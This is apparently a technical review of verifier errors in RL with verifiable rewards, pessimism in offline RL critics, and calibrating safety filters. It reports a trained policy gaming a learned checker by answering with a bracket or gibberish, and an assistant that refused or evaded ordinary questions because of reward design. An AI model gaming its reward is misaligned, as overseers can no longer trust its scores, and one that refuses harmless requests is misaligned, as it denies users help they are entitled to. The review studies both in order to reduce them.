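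| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-7B, rules only | Qwen2.5-7B, with TinyV | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, rules only | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with TinyV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HardVerify-Math | 58.6 | 68.7 | 62.7 | 69.1 |
| MATH | 72.4 | 73.4 | 79.8 | 80.8 |
| AMC | 44.6 | 43.4 | 48.2 | 53.0 |
| Olympiad | 31.7 | 32.4 | 38.0 | 37.0 |

The average gains are 2.6 and 2.8 percentage points, but they come mostly from HardVerify-Math, which Xu and colleagues built from 250 problems that Prime Verifier had misgraded at least once. On the other three benchmarks, the average gains are 0.2 and 1.6 points. A language model graded HardVerify-Math, but Prime Verifier graded the other three, so the gains there could be underestimates because it may have rejected correct answers.

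### Which checkers reject and which accept

Gupta and Joshi conclude from their survey that the direction of a checker's errors depends on what it tests and who wrote it. When rules that compare an answer with a key make errors, they mostly reject correct answers. Language models acting as judges mostly err by accepting wrong ones, but there are exceptions. The first two rows below come from Cai, Wang and colleagues, the third from another study in the survey, and the last three from El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*.

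| Checker | Correct answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Answer-matching rules, mathematics | 10.4% | 0% |
| Language model judge, mathematics | 16.2% | 33.6% |
| Weak judge with a rubric, medicine | 6.8% | 10.3% |
| AceMath-7B-RM, a mathematics reward model | 39.2% | 2.0% |
| Llama3.1-8B-ORM, a mathematics reward model | 32.4% | 21.6% |
| RM-Mistral-7B, a reward model used on code | 23.3% | 53% |

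The judge in the second row rejected more correct answers and accepted more wrong ones than the rules did.

AceMath-7B-RM's 39.2% rate of rejecting correct solutions depends partly on the acceptance threshold that El Mansouri and colleagues chose. They measured error rates on about 750 correct solutions to a set of school mathematics problems and as many wrong ones, which they made by changing numbers in correct solutions. A policy's real mistakes may be harder to spot than altered numbers, so the reward model could accept wrong solutions more often during training than the 2.0% measured in this test.

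*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested three rule-based answer checkers on four mathematics datasets, with GPT-4o as the trusted judge. Its figures imply that a simple checker that mostly compares text rejected an average of 14% of correct answers, while the two that also interpret LaTeX rejected 7–8%. On general science questions, where answers are more varied, the same three checkers rejected 42–65% of correct answers. At least 98% of the answers they accepted were correct.

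Tests written by language models often reject correct programs. Test suites tend to accept wrong programs because they don't cover every case, so Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, had a model write extra tests to block known wrong solutions. Of the 105 tests that gave a clear result, 65 (61.9%) failed on the correct solution. Rajan examined six of the faulty tests more closely and found mistakes such as a wrong import path and an assertion that contradicted the function's documentation. The share of correct programs rejected could be even higher than this share of tests, because a program must usually pass every test.

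Tests written by people can have the same fault. Rajan cites an OpenAI audit of 138 hard tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, which found that the tests for at least 59.4% of them rejected correct solutions. Those tasks were not a random sample, so the figure doesn't apply to the whole benchmark.

### Why hard problems suffer most

False rejections are most common on hard problems, partly because their answers tend to be more complicated. A formula or a set of solutions can be written in many more equivalent ways than an integer can. Huang and colleagues found that Math-Verify rejected 5% of correct answers on the easiest of their four datasets and 12% on one of the harder ones. It also rejected a larger share of the correct answers from stronger models. They attribute this to complex problems that only those models can solve.

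A checker without an answer key has to judge the solution itself. This probably explains why the checker described earlier rejected 49% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems.

Some problems may also look hard only because of the checker. Developers often measure difficulty by the share of a model's answers that a checker accepts. If the answer key has an awkward form, a problem that the model always solves can appear impossible. Selecting the problems with the lowest acceptance rates concentrates false rejections in the training set.

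Hard problems lose more of their training signal than easy ones, even when the false rejection rate is the same for both. The table shows how often a group of eight answers contains at least one that the checker accepts.

| True success rate | No false rejections | 40% of correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.6% | 94% |
| 20% | 83% | 64% |
| 5% | 34% | 22% |

At a success rate of 50%, the checker's mistakes remove about one in twenty of these groups. At 5%, they remove more than a third, because a group rarely has a second correct answer to make up for the rejected one.

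### Asking a second checker about the rejects

Huang and colleagues tested what they call a *hybrid checker*, which uses the same arrangement as TinyV. Rules mark every answer first, and a language model reviews only the answers that the rules reject. Because the rules' acceptances are reliable, the model does not need to run on every answer.

On one dataset, adding a 1.5-billion-parameter model to the checker cut the share of correct answers it rejected from 6.5% to 3.2%. Used alone, the model rejected 23% of correct answers, partly because small models overcomplicate simple cases.

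The added training time depends mainly on whether the second checker reasons before it decides. TinyV, which outputs a single label, added 6% to the time per training step. The model in the hybrid checker, which writes out its reasoning, added 25.7% to training time. Xu and colleagues also tried a version of TinyV that reasons first, which trained policies about equally well but took 54 hours per run instead of 19.

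### Correcting the rewards statistically

Instead of looking for the rejected answers, a developer can adjust the rewards for the checker's known error rates. El Mansouri and colleagues use

corrected reward = (reward − a) ÷ (1 − a − f)

where a is the false acceptance rate and f the false rejection rate. For AceMath-7B-RM, a is 0.020 and f is 0.392, so an accepted answer gets 1.67 and a rejected one gets −0.03. A correct answer then averages exactly 1 and a wrong one exactly 0, as they would with a perfect checker.

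GRPO cancels this correction because it divides by the group's standard deviation, so shifting all the rewards by one constant and multiplying them by another doesn't change the advantages. El Mansouri and colleagues therefore divide by an estimate of what the standard deviation would be under a perfect checker, or use a variant called Dr. GRPO that skips the division.

In Dr. GRPO, the correction only multiplies every advantage by the same number (1.70 for AceMath-7B-RM), because random errors of this kind shrink the average gradient without changing its direction. A developer could get a similar effect by weakening the penalty that keeps the policy close to the starting model and adjusting the learning rate, so a fair comparison would tune both.

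El Mansouri and colleagues also ran GRPO with the form of the correction that the division should cancel. By their algebra, this should match ordinary GRPO, but it scored 3.7 points lower with one reward model and 0.8 higher with the other. They interpret the drop as evidence that a correction needs both parts. If the algebra is right, the drop more likely reflects chance, so a gain of two or three points from a single run is weak evidence.

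The method of Cai, Wang and colleagues needs only the checker's false rejection rate, f. One rate can be enough if each accepted answer gets a weight of f and each rejected answer gets a weight of f − 1. If f is 0.4, the weights are 0.4 and −0.6. The checker accepts 60% of correct answers and rejects 40%, so a correct answer's average weight is 0.6 × 0.4 − 0.4 × 0.6 = 0. A wrong answer's average weight is −0.6 if the checker never accepts one, and −0.55 if it accepts 5%. On average, training pushes down only the wrong answers, and the developer doesn't need to know how many of them the checker accepts.

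A small second checker can estimate during training how often the main checker rejects correct answers, and this estimate can be used to correct for the errors. In a test where the main checker rejected answers because of their format, the score was 31.2 with this correction and 20.4 without it.

When the checker scores every answer in a group zero, neither correction can identify which answers were correct. Both also assume that the checker's mistakes depend only on whether an answer is correct. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which the answer key contained a model's typical mistakes, and the method failed even when it used the true error rates.

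### Repairing the key and the tests

A wrong answer key makes a checker reject the right answer and accept the wrong one that matches the key. A second checker that relies on the same key will usually repeat the mistake. In Gupta and Joshi's survey, checking the keys again was the only remedy that worked. They report that about 11% of the reference solutions in HumanEval, a programming benchmark, are wrong. In another study, researchers collected a model's "wrong" answers to build a deliberately bad key, and 16.4% of those answers were correct.

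Developers can run every new code test on a known correct solution and discard any test the solution fails. In Rajan's study, this removed all 65 faulty tests. The method won't catch a test that accepts the known solution but rejects a different correct one, for example because it requires a particular error message.

Another option is to train only on problems whose answers are easy to check. Xu and colleagues tested this with Qwen2.5-7B. Training on easily checked problems gave 53.0% on HardVerify-Math, while training on harder-to-check problems with the same rules gave 58.6%. The comparison slightly favours the harder problems because half of HardVerify-Math comes from the same collection as they do, although the two sets share no problems.

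### How much the repairs gain

The improvements in trained policies are mostly small. The table gives gains over the uncorrected checker in percentage points.

| Repair | Source | Gain | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyV on rejects, mathematics | Xu and colleagues | 2.6 and 2.8 | 6% more time per step |
| Hybrid checker, mathematics | Huang and colleagues | 2.3 | 25.7% more training time |
| Hybrid checker, science | Huang and colleagues | 3.6 | running a second model on rejects |
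| More accurate checker (xVerify) in place of Math-Verify | Gupta and Joshi | 0.8 | running a model instead of rules |
| Correction with the false rejection rate | Cai, Wang and colleagues | 1.2–2.8 | a second opinion on about 10% of rejects |
| Correction with both rates, mathematics | El Mansouri and colleagues | 2.3–6.7 | about 1,500 labelled examples |
| Correction with both rates, code | El Mansouri and colleagues | 0.1 and 1.5 | a labelled set of examples |

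The gains are small partly because training tolerates many random errors. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, added errors to the rewards of a model learning to program. When the errors affected whole groups of answers, the final reward stayed within about 1 point of the error-free run at error rates up to 20%, and within about 2 points at 30%, though the confidence intervals include larger losses. Errors in individual answers did more damage, with Gupta and Joshi reporting, from the same study, losses of 3.0–4.7 points when 10% of individual rewards were wrong.

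More computing time may not close the remaining gap. *Rate or Fate?*, by Rad, Filom and colleagues, analyses when random errors merely slow learning and when they reverse it. If errors only slowed learning, a longer run or more answers per problem should make up for them. But *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* tested this on two small models and found that the accuracy gap persisted even with many more answers per problem. The hybrid checker's 2.3-point advantage also persisted as training continued.

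The case for repairing a rule-based checker is strongest where it fails most often. The hybrid checker brought its largest gain on science questions, where Math-Verify rejected 53% of correct answers.

### How a repair can add false acceptances

A second checker for rejected answers processes mostly wrong ones. If the rules reject 100 correct answers and 900 wrong ones, a second checker that accepts 60% of the correct answers and 5% of the wrong ones recovers 60 correct answers but also accepts 45 wrong ones. The hybrid checker that cut false rejections from 6.5% to 3.2% also raised the share of accepted answers that were wrong from 0.5% to 1.4%.

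The second checker can then accept more wrong answers as the policy learns what it accepts. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned their 1.5-billion-parameter model to judge answers better. It recognised 62% of the correct answers that the first checker had rejected, up from 49%, and a larger share of the answers it accepted were right. But the policy trained with it averaged 55.6% on the mathematics benchmarks, compared with 57.3% for the policy trained with the original model. After about 450 steps, the training reward rose sharply while GPT-4o's assessment of the same answers fell. The policy had learned to answer with a single bracket or a long string of gibberish. On science questions, a policy trained with the fine-tuned checker finished at 35.9%, below the 36.4% it scored before training.

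A checker that gives its verdict without reasoning may be harder to fool. When Huang and colleagues used one such model, xVerify, in the hybrid checker, the training reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's assessment throughout. TinyV doesn't reason either, but Gupta and Joshi point out that nobody has reported its false acceptance rate.

Reward can rise after a repair whether the checker is accepting more correct answers or more wrong ones. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, show that the signals available during training are generally not enough to detect wrong answers that the checker accepts, and use separate audits of correctness to reduce these errors. With a hybrid checker, the audit can focus on answers that the second checker accepted after the rules rejected them, because these include every false acceptance that the repair adds.

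## Setting the pessimism of a critic

Unlike a checker, which scores finished work, a critic predicts future reward and learns largely from its own predictions. Random errors in those predictions make critics overestimate reward. The standard fixes lower uncertain estimates, often by too much.

### Why critics overestimate

Most methods train a critic without waiting for an episode to end. After each action, they move its estimate towards a *target*:

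y = r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)

Here r is the reward for the action, s′ is the next state, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. The discount factor γ, often 0.99, gives later rewards less weight.

Taking the maximum tends to select actions whose estimates are too high, as in the optimizer's curse. Suppose the robot arm has two possible next actions, both worth 5, and each estimate is equally likely to be 1 too high or 1 too low. The higher estimate is 6 three times out of four, so it averages 5.5. The target passes this excess back to the previous state, where taking the maximum adds more. An error of b at every step builds up to bγ/(1 − γ), which is 99b when γ is 0.99.

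Learning algorithms for robots with continuous actions usually do not take an explicit maximum over actions, because a policy network proposes a single action. In *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*, Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018) proved that overestimation can still arise, because training moves the policy towards actions the critic scores highly. They measured it on two simulated robots, one that walks and one that hops. The critic's average estimate over 10,000 states was clearly higher than the average return from 1,000 episodes with the same policy.

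### Taking the lower of two critics

Fujimoto and colleagues' remedy, *clipped double Q-learning*, trains two critics and uses the lower estimate in the target:

y = r + γ · min(Q₁(s′, a′), Q₂(s′, a′))

An older method has each critic evaluate the actions that the other one favours. This removes the overestimation bias if the critics' errors are independent. But the two critics learn from the same stored data and from each other's estimates, and Fujimoto and colleagues found that some overestimation remained. They accept that taking the minimum of the two estimates may cause underestimation, but they consider this far preferable to overestimation because the policy avoids actions with low estimates and so doesn't spread the error. However, a policy that avoids these actions also seldom gathers the evidence that would correct their estimates.

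He and Hou (2020), in *Reducing Estimation Bias via Weighted Delayed Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient*, calculated the size of the underestimate. If the two critics' errors are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of σ, the lower estimate has an average error of

−σ/√π ≈ −0.56σ

With σ = 0.1, each target is too low by about 0.056. With a discount factor of 0.99, this error accumulates over many steps until the value estimate is too low by 99 × 0.056, or about 5.6. If the arm earns 0.1 per step indefinitely, its policy is worth 10, but the critics' estimate would be about 4.4.

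The figure of −5.6 assumes that the two critics' errors are independent. If the errors have a correlation of ρ, the average error of the minimum is −σ√((1 − ρ)/π). A correlation of 0.9 shrinks the total underestimate from 5.6 to about 1.8, and two identical critics would give no underestimate. The calculation also assumes that each critic is right on average, but training the policy tends to push the estimates up. The two biases can partly cancel, so a developer has to measure the net error. He and Hou measured it on a simulated four-legged robot and found that a single critic overestimated the true value, while the lower of two critics underestimated it. A weighted combination of the two critics came closer, and policies trained with it did at least as well on every task they tried.

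Adding critics makes the minimum more pessimistic. For N independent errors spread evenly between −δ and δ, He and Hou's formula gives an average of −δ(N − 1)/(N + 1). That is −0.33δ for two critics and −0.82δ for ten. (The paper gives −0.5δ for two, which doesn't match its own formula.)

Taking the minimum of the two critics lowers noisy estimates the most, so it can change the ranking of actions. If all the estimates were equally noisy, it would lower them equally and leave the ranking intact. Suppose a side lift is worth 0.1 more than a lift from above, but its estimates have a standard deviation of 0.4 instead of 0.1. The minimum lowers the side lift by 0.23 and the other by 0.06, so the side lift scores lower even though it is better. Fujimoto and colleagues regard this preference for predictable states as a benefit, since it makes changes to the policy safer. It is harmful when the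 best behaviour is also the noisiest, as in the small test by Turcato and colleagues described earlier. They also tried averaging the two critics, which performed between the minimum and the maximum on the four tasks where the minimum won. Since no rule was best on every task, they propose choosing between the lower and higher estimates during training, based on which brings more reward.

A single dial covers all these rules. Nauman, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Overestimation, Overfitting, and Plasticity in Actor-Critic*, write the pessimistic estimate as

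mean of the critics − k × their standard deviation

With two critics, k = 1 gives the minimum, k = 0 the average and k = −1 the maximum.

Reducing the noise in a critic's estimates may work better than lowering the estimates to allow for it. Nauman and colleagues compared 64 designs on 14 simulated tasks. Clipped double Q-learning often made agents perform worse when they also used general safeguards for neural networks, such as normalisation or periodically resetting the weights. Layer normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network, reduced overestimation more than methods designed for that purpose, but it did poorly on one set of manipulation tasks, where spectral normalisation worked better. Overestimation was still associated with poor performance, so these results are a reason to address it differently.

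### Pessimistic value iteration

A learner with only a fixed log can't test its overestimates by trying them, so it has more need of pessimism. *Pessimistic value iteration*, which Jin, Yang and Wang analysed in 2021, applies the penalty Γ introduced earlier. It works backwards from the last step of the task:

1. Estimate each action's value from the log, as its average reward plus the value of the states that follow.
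2. Subtract Γ.
3. Pick the action with the highest remaining value, and use that value when estimating the step before.

A simple penalty is Γ = c/√n, where n is the number of times the log contains that action in that state and c sets the strength of the penalty. Sampling error also shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

A short argument shows what the penalty achieves. Take a single decision, and suppose that Γ is large enough for every unpenalised estimate to be within Γ of the true value Q. Let Q̂ be the penalised estimate, a\* the best action and â the action that the learner picks. Then

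Q(â) ≥ Q̂(â) ≥ Q̂(a\*) ≥ Q(a\*) − 2Γ(a\*)

The first step holds because a penalised estimate is never above the true value. The second holds because the learner picked â. The third holds because the estimate for a\* may already be too low by Γ(a\*) before the penalty subtracts another Γ(a\*). The learner therefore loses at most 2Γ(a\*), however little data the log has on the other actions.

Suppose c is 2 and the log holds 400 lifts from above and four from the side. The penalty is 0.1 for lifting from above and 1 for lifting from the side. The learner loses at most 0.2 if lifting from above is better, but can lose up to 2 if lifting from the side is better.

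In a longer task, these losses add up along the path of the best policy, so the log has to cover what that policy would do. This is called single-policy or partial coverage. *Semi-pessimistic Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) contrasts it with the full coverage that methods without pessimism typically need, where the log must include everything that any policy might do. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (Yin, Wang and Wang, 2025) calls single-policy coverage "arguably the weakest assumption" for learning the best achievable value accurately.

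This is the strongest theoretical argument for pessimism, because a log of competent work may cover good behaviour well and bad behaviour hardly at all. But the guarantee needs more than coverage. Che (2025), in *A Tutorial*, lists a positive result for environments whose rewards and transitions are linear in known features, and a negative result for cases where the only assumption besides coverage is that the critic can represent one policy's values. If the log omits something the best policy relies on, pessimism can't supply it. In that case, according to *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, reliable improvement is impossible without further assumptions.

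Calculating a suitable Γ is also difficult because, as Zhu and colleagues explain, each round of estimation builds on the penalised values from the previous round, and the lower bound has to hold in every round at once. A standard correction divides the permitted chance of error by the number of rounds. With a 5% chance of error overall and 100 rounds, each round gets 0.05%. For normally distributed errors, that raises the penalty from 1.64 to 3.29 standard errors.

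### Conservative Q-Learning

Counting examples is impractical when states are camera images, because the same image almost never recurs. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, avoid counts by adding a penalty to the critic's training loss. Their method, CQL, minimises

α · (E_μ[Q] − E_β[Q]) + ½ · E_β[(Q − y)²]

In each state, β(a) is the share of logged actions that are a, and μ(a) is the probability of a under a distribution the designer chooses, usually one close to the current policy. The first term, scaled by α, lowers the values of actions that are likely under μ and raises those of actions in the log. The last term is the ordinary loss, which pulls Q towards the target y.

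If the critic can store a separate value for each action, the minimum has a simple form. Setting the derivative for action a to zero gives

α(μ(a) − β(a)) + β(a)(Q(a) − y(a)) = 0

and therefore

Q(a) = y(a) − α(μ(a)/β(a) − 1)

An action loses value if μ favours it more than the log does, and gains value if the log favours it more.

Suppose 95% of the logged lifts are from above and worth 7, while 5% are from the side and worth 10. If μ is 0.5 for each and the targets are exactly right, the lift from above scores 7 + 0.47α and the side lift scores 10 − 9α.

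| α | Lift from above (worth 7) | Side lift (worth 10) | Learner's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.00 | 10.00 | side |
| 0.1 | 7.05 | 9.10 | side |
| 0.3 | 7.14 | 7.30 | side |
| 0.5 | 7.24 | 5.50 | above |
| 1 | 7.47 | 1.00 | above |

When α is above about 0.32, the learner picks the worse lift. The penalty alone causes the side lift's local dip, because the data contained no error.

A developer who compared the critic's average estimate with the average return on logged actions would see no bias, even at an α of 1. At every α in the table, the increase for the common lift cancels the decrease for the rare one, so the critic's average over the logged lifts equals the average return in the log, 0.95 × 7 + 0.05 × 10 = 7.15.

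In practice μ isn't fixed. A common version of CQL makes μ(a) proportional to exp(Q(a)), so the penalty concentrates on actions with high estimates. The threshold in the example stays at 0.32, because at that α the two lifts have equal values and μ gives each 0.5. Above the threshold, the penalty on the side lift shrinks as its value falls. At α = 1, the side lift scores about 6.1 and the lift from above 7.2, so the learner still makes the wrong choice.

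CQL's penalty depends on an action's share of the log, not on how many examples there are. With α = 0.5 and μ = 0.5, CQL lowers the side lift's value by 4.5 whether the log has 5 side lifts among 100 lifts or 50,000 among a million, even though 5 examples are weak evidence and 50,000 are ample. Pessimistic value iteration with c = 2 would subtract 0.9 in the first case and 0.009 in the second. Kumar and colleagues prove that the α needed to prevent overestimation shrinks as the data grow, so a developer who collects more data should try a smaller α.

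Mixed logs are hard for the same reason. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) mixed expert data with random data for two simulated robots and found that CQL did worse as the share of random data rose. The expert's actions then make up a smaller share of the log, so the formula penalises them more heavily.

CQL guarantees a lower bound on the value of the policy as a whole, but individual actions can still score too high, as the lift from above does in the table. Ignoring sampling error, CQL underestimates the policy's value in a single decision by α times the chi-squared divergence, which measures how far the policy's choices differ from the log's. For a policy that uses both lifts equally, the divergence is 4.26, so an α of 0.1 lowers the estimate by 0.43. This error accumulates over time. If every state in a long task had the same divergence, a discount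 factor of 0.99 would multiply the 0.43 by 100.

Despite these faults, CQL performed much better than earlier offline methods. Kumar and colleagues report final returns two to five times as high on many tasks. On several datasets collected from people, CQL was the only method they tested that beat simply imitating the data.

### What excess pessimism costs

The guarantee is a weaker argument for pessimism than it first appears, because optimism has a matching one. Suppose that, in the single decision above, the learner adds Γ to each estimate instead of subtracting it. By similar steps, it loses at most 2Γ(â), where â is again the action it picks. Pessimism does badly when the best action is rare in the log, and optimism does badly when a poor action is rare. If nothing is known about which actions are good, their worst cases are equally bad.

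Xiao and colleagues (2021) proved a general version of this for a single choice among several options in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*. Optimistic, neutral and pessimistic rules are all *minimax optimal*, meaning that no rule has a smaller worst-case loss, up to minor factors. They also showed that any rule that performs optimally in one environment must do far worse than necessary in some other. To justify pessimism, they had to change the criterion to give less weight to problems where the best option's value is inherently hard to estimate from the log.

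The right amount of pessimism therefore depends on how the log was produced. If skilled operators produced it, the best actions are probably common and pessimism does little harm. If it comes from random exploration, a rare action is as likely to be good as a common one, and penalising it for being rare discards useful information.

Low values cause a different problem when a policy trained on a log then learns from live experience. Nakamoto and colleagues (2023), in *Cal-QL*, found that CQL's values can be so far below real returns that the policy first unlearns what it knew. Even a uniform shift that did no harm offline can cause this, because live training compares the low estimates with real returns. Suppose the arm's usual lift is worth 7, but the critic scores it at 2 and everything else lower. The ranking is right, so the policy works. During live training, the arm happens to try a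 clumsy lift that is really worth 4. The critic raises its estimate for that lift to 4 but still scores the usual lift at 2, so the policy switches to the clumsy one. It recovers only after more tries at the usual lift raise that estimate too.

Cal-QL stops the penalty from pushing values below those of a reference policy, such as the one that produced the log. If that policy's value is 5, the estimate for the usual lift stays at about 5 or above, which is higher than the clumsy lift's 4. The penalty still applies to anything that scores above the reference, so most of the protection against overestimation remains.

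### Methods that aim for less pessimism

One way to need less of a penalty is to rely less on guesses about actions outside the log. An ordinary target uses one logged reward and then the critic's estimate for the learned policy's next action, which may be an action the log never contains. *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (May 2026) proposes a method called CPQL, which follows the log for up to five steps. At each step, it mixes the critic's estimate with what happened next in the log:

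target now = r + γ · [(1 − λ) · Q(s′, π) + λ · target at the next step]

Here Q(s′, π) is the critic's estimate for the learned policy's action. The weight λ moves the critic towards the value of a policy that mixes the logged behaviour, with weight λ, and the learned policy, with weight 1 − λ. CQL's penalty biases the estimate of the mixed policy's value less. In the lifting example, a λ of 0.5 would halve the underestimate from 4.26α to 2.13α.

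The table shows average scores on D4RL, a standard set of offline benchmarks where a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100. IQL never evaluates the critic on actions outside the log, and EPQ penalises only states where the log has too few of the relevant actions.

| Tasks | Imitation | CQL | IQL | EPQ | CPQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking and running (15 datasets) | 49.6 | 67.3 | 68.9 | 79.6 | 83.5 |
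| Simulated hand (8 datasets) | 11.7 | 11.7 | 14.8 | 16.1 | 20.8 |
| Maze navigation (6 datasets) | 20.0 | 50.6 | 63.0 | 54.4 | 66.3 |

CQL did no better than imitation on the simulated hand. Among the walking and running datasets, CPQL's largest relative gains over CQL came on random data, where it scored 31.5 on the hopping robot against CQL's 7.9. On one simple maze, CPQL did worse than CQL, scoring 68.6 against 84.0. CPQL's developers reran CQL to get its walking and running scores, so those scores may understate what CQL could achieve with careful tuning.

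Small changes in α can alter CQL's results substantially, according to three earlier studies cited in the CPQL paper. The paper's own sweep of α on a simulated walking robot shows the same. Over the range tested, CPQL did better than CQL, its results varied less, and it worked well with a small α.

The paper also tested live training after offline training. Agents trained offline with CQL performed worse at first, and a larger α made the drop worse. Cal-QL avoided the drop but improved much more slowly. CPQL either avoided the drop or recovered from it quickly. CPQL's main weakness is that following a poor log for several steps builds that log's mistakes into the targets. The paper acknowledges that the ordinary one-step target, which CPQL reproduces with λ = 0, can be preferable on low-quality data.

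Zhu and colleagues apply pessimism only to the reward. They studied adaptive brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease, where an implant records brain signals every second but a score for slowness of movement arrives only every two minutes. They predict the missing rewards and subtract a margin for uncertainty from each prediction. An ordinary critic then learns from these lowered rewards with no further penalty, so the method doesn't apply the pessimism again at every round of estimation.

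The method needs the data with rewards to cover the best policy, and the whole dataset to cover everything. To test it, Zhu and colleagues fitted models to recordings from one patient and simulated 160 observations with rewards and 19,200 without. The results are averages over 200 repetitions. Higher (less negative) values are better.

| Treatment of missing rewards | Total reward |
|---|---|
| Assume the lowest possible reward | −1205 |
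| Discard observations without rewards | −1198 |
| Discard them, and lower the known rewards for uncertainty | −1179 |
| Predict rewards, no pessimism | −1166 |
| Pessimistic rewards and a pessimistic critic | −1142 |
| Pessimistic rewards and an ordinary critic | −1124 |

Some pessimism helped, but too much was worse than discarding 99% of the data. Assuming the lowest reward fails because the error in the labels stays the same no matter how many real rewards are collected. The comparison between the last two rows is harder to interpret because the two methods also estimate uncertainty differently.

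This test favoured the method because the simulated stimulation was random and covered all the options. In another experiment, Zhu and colleagues varied the behaviour that produced the data without rewards. Pessimism about the reward alone did better with data from near-random behaviour, while adding pessimism about what happens next did better with data from a policy close to the best one. This agrees with the earlier argument that pessimism suits logs of skilled work.

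Other researchers still treat overestimation as the main danger. Zhang, Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, add pessimism to two existing methods and report better results with both. When calculating targets, they shift the policy's action slightly towards actions with a high value and little disagreement between the critics. They reduce this shift to zero during training, arguing that a better policy needs less pessimism.

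### Choosing α

No formula gives the right α for a real task, because the theoretical values depend on constants that nobody knows. The same procedure works for CQL's α, the c in pessimistic value iteration and the k for a group of critics.

The first step is to compare the critic's estimates with the returns the policy collects. Fujimoto and colleagues' measurement, described above, is a good example to follow if a simulator is available. Nauman and colleagues used a version that takes less computation, averaging five runs from each state and action. The returns need the same discount factor as the critic, and the runs must be long enough to capture most of the return. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a constant reward, the first 100 steps provide only 63% of the total.

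Without a simulator, the only returns available are those in the log, which come from the policy that produced it. They still give a useful floor for the value of a learned policy that is meant to improve on the logged one. If the critic's estimate falls below the average logged return from the same starting states, either the learned policy is worse than the logged one or the critic is too pessimistic.

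The next step is to train with several values of α, spaced by factors of two or three and including one close to zero. In the lifting example, a developer who tried only 0.5 and 1 would see the same choice both times and might conclude that α made no difference. If the policy's behaviour changes sharply between two neighbouring values, it helps to check which actions the policy stopped choosing and how common they are in the log.

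The critic's ranking of actions should then be checked separately from the level of its estimates. This requires pairs of actions from similar states, with enough recorded outcomes to show which is better. The share of pairs ranked correctly should be calculated separately for pairs where the better action is rare, because an overall figure would mostly reflect common actions, which CQL's penalty tends to favour.

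| Level of the estimates | Ranking | Likely adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Too high | Poor actions with little data rank first | Increase α |
| Too low | Correct | Keep α for offline use, but raise the level before live training, as Cal-QL does |
| Too low | Good but rare actions rank too low | Reduce α |
| Right on average | Good but rare actions rank too low | Reduce α, because opposite errors are cancelling |

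Finally, it helps to reserve some live trials for choosing α, wherever they are safe to run. If 100 trials with the arm are available for five candidate values, each value gets 20. At that sample size, a policy that succeeds 70% of the time and one that succeeds 50% of the time differ by only 1.3 standard errors, which could easily be chance. If offline checks first narrow the field to two values, each gets 50 trials and the difference rises to about 2.1 standard errors. The winner's measured success rate will tend to be too high because of the optimizer's curse, so an unbiased estimate of its performance requires a few more trials that were not used to choose it.

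In some settings, such as medical treatment, even a few trials may be too risky. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* recommends first estimating how well the log covers the new policy. If coverage is poor, it advises reporting a range for the policy's value and delaying deployment until more data are available.

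## Setting safety filters that do not block legitimate use

Designers of safety filters also score uncertain cases low on purpose, but here it hurts users, because a harmless request that looks risky gets no answer or a worse one. The excess caution can come from a separate classifier that blocks or reroutes requests, or from a reward that trains the model itself to refuse.

### Refusals from a filter and refusals from training

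Developers can move a separate classifier's threshold without retraining the main model, and each intervention leaves a record for them to audit.

Refusals that a model learns in training are harder to find and undo. Developers often reward harmlessness alongside helpfulness, for instance with

reward = h + λs

where h scores helpfulness, s scores harmlessness and λ sets the weight of harmlessness. A refusal is almost never harmful, so it earns a high s whatever the prompt. Take the user who asks how to "kill" a computer process. A good answer deserves 1 on both scales, while a refusal gets 0 for helpfulness and 1 for harmlessness. If the harmlessness model reacts to the alarming word and gives the answer only 0.3, the answer totals 1 + 0.3λ and the refusal totals λ. Refusing then pays whenever λ is above about 1.4.

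Human raters can create the same incentive. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) describe an earlier Anthropic assistant that often avoided controversial questions and could stay evasive for the rest of a conversation after one objectionable request. They traced this to raters who had rewarded evasive replies to harmful requests.

One remedy is to multiply the two scores instead of adding them, as OpenAI researchers did in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025). In the example, the answer then scores 1 × 0.3 = 0.3 and a bare refusal scores 0 × 1 = 0, so the answer scores higher even though its harmlessness score is still too low. A truly dangerous answer has a harmlessness score near 0, so its product is still near 0.

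### Why most flags are wrong when harm is rare

Suppose a service handles 10 million sessions, of which 1 in 10,000 is harmful. Its classifier catches 99% of the harmful sessions and flags 1% of the harmless ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 990 | 10 | 1,000 |
| Harmless | 99,990 | 9,899,010 | 9,999,000 |

The classifier is right 99% of the time, yet it interrupts about 101 harmless sessions for each harmful one it catches. *Precision*, the share of flags that are correct, is just under 1%. In general,

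precision = πd ÷ (πd + (1 − π)f)

where π is the share of sessions that are harmful, d is the share of harmful sessions caught and f is the false rejection rate. When π is tiny, f largely determines the result.

| Classifier | Harmful sessions missed | Harmless sessions flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 10 | 99,990 | 1% |
| Catches 99.9% of harm | 1 | 99,990 | 1% |
| Flags 0.1% of harmless sessions | 10 | 9,999 | 9% |
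| Flags 0.01% of harmless sessions | 10 | 1,000 | 50% |

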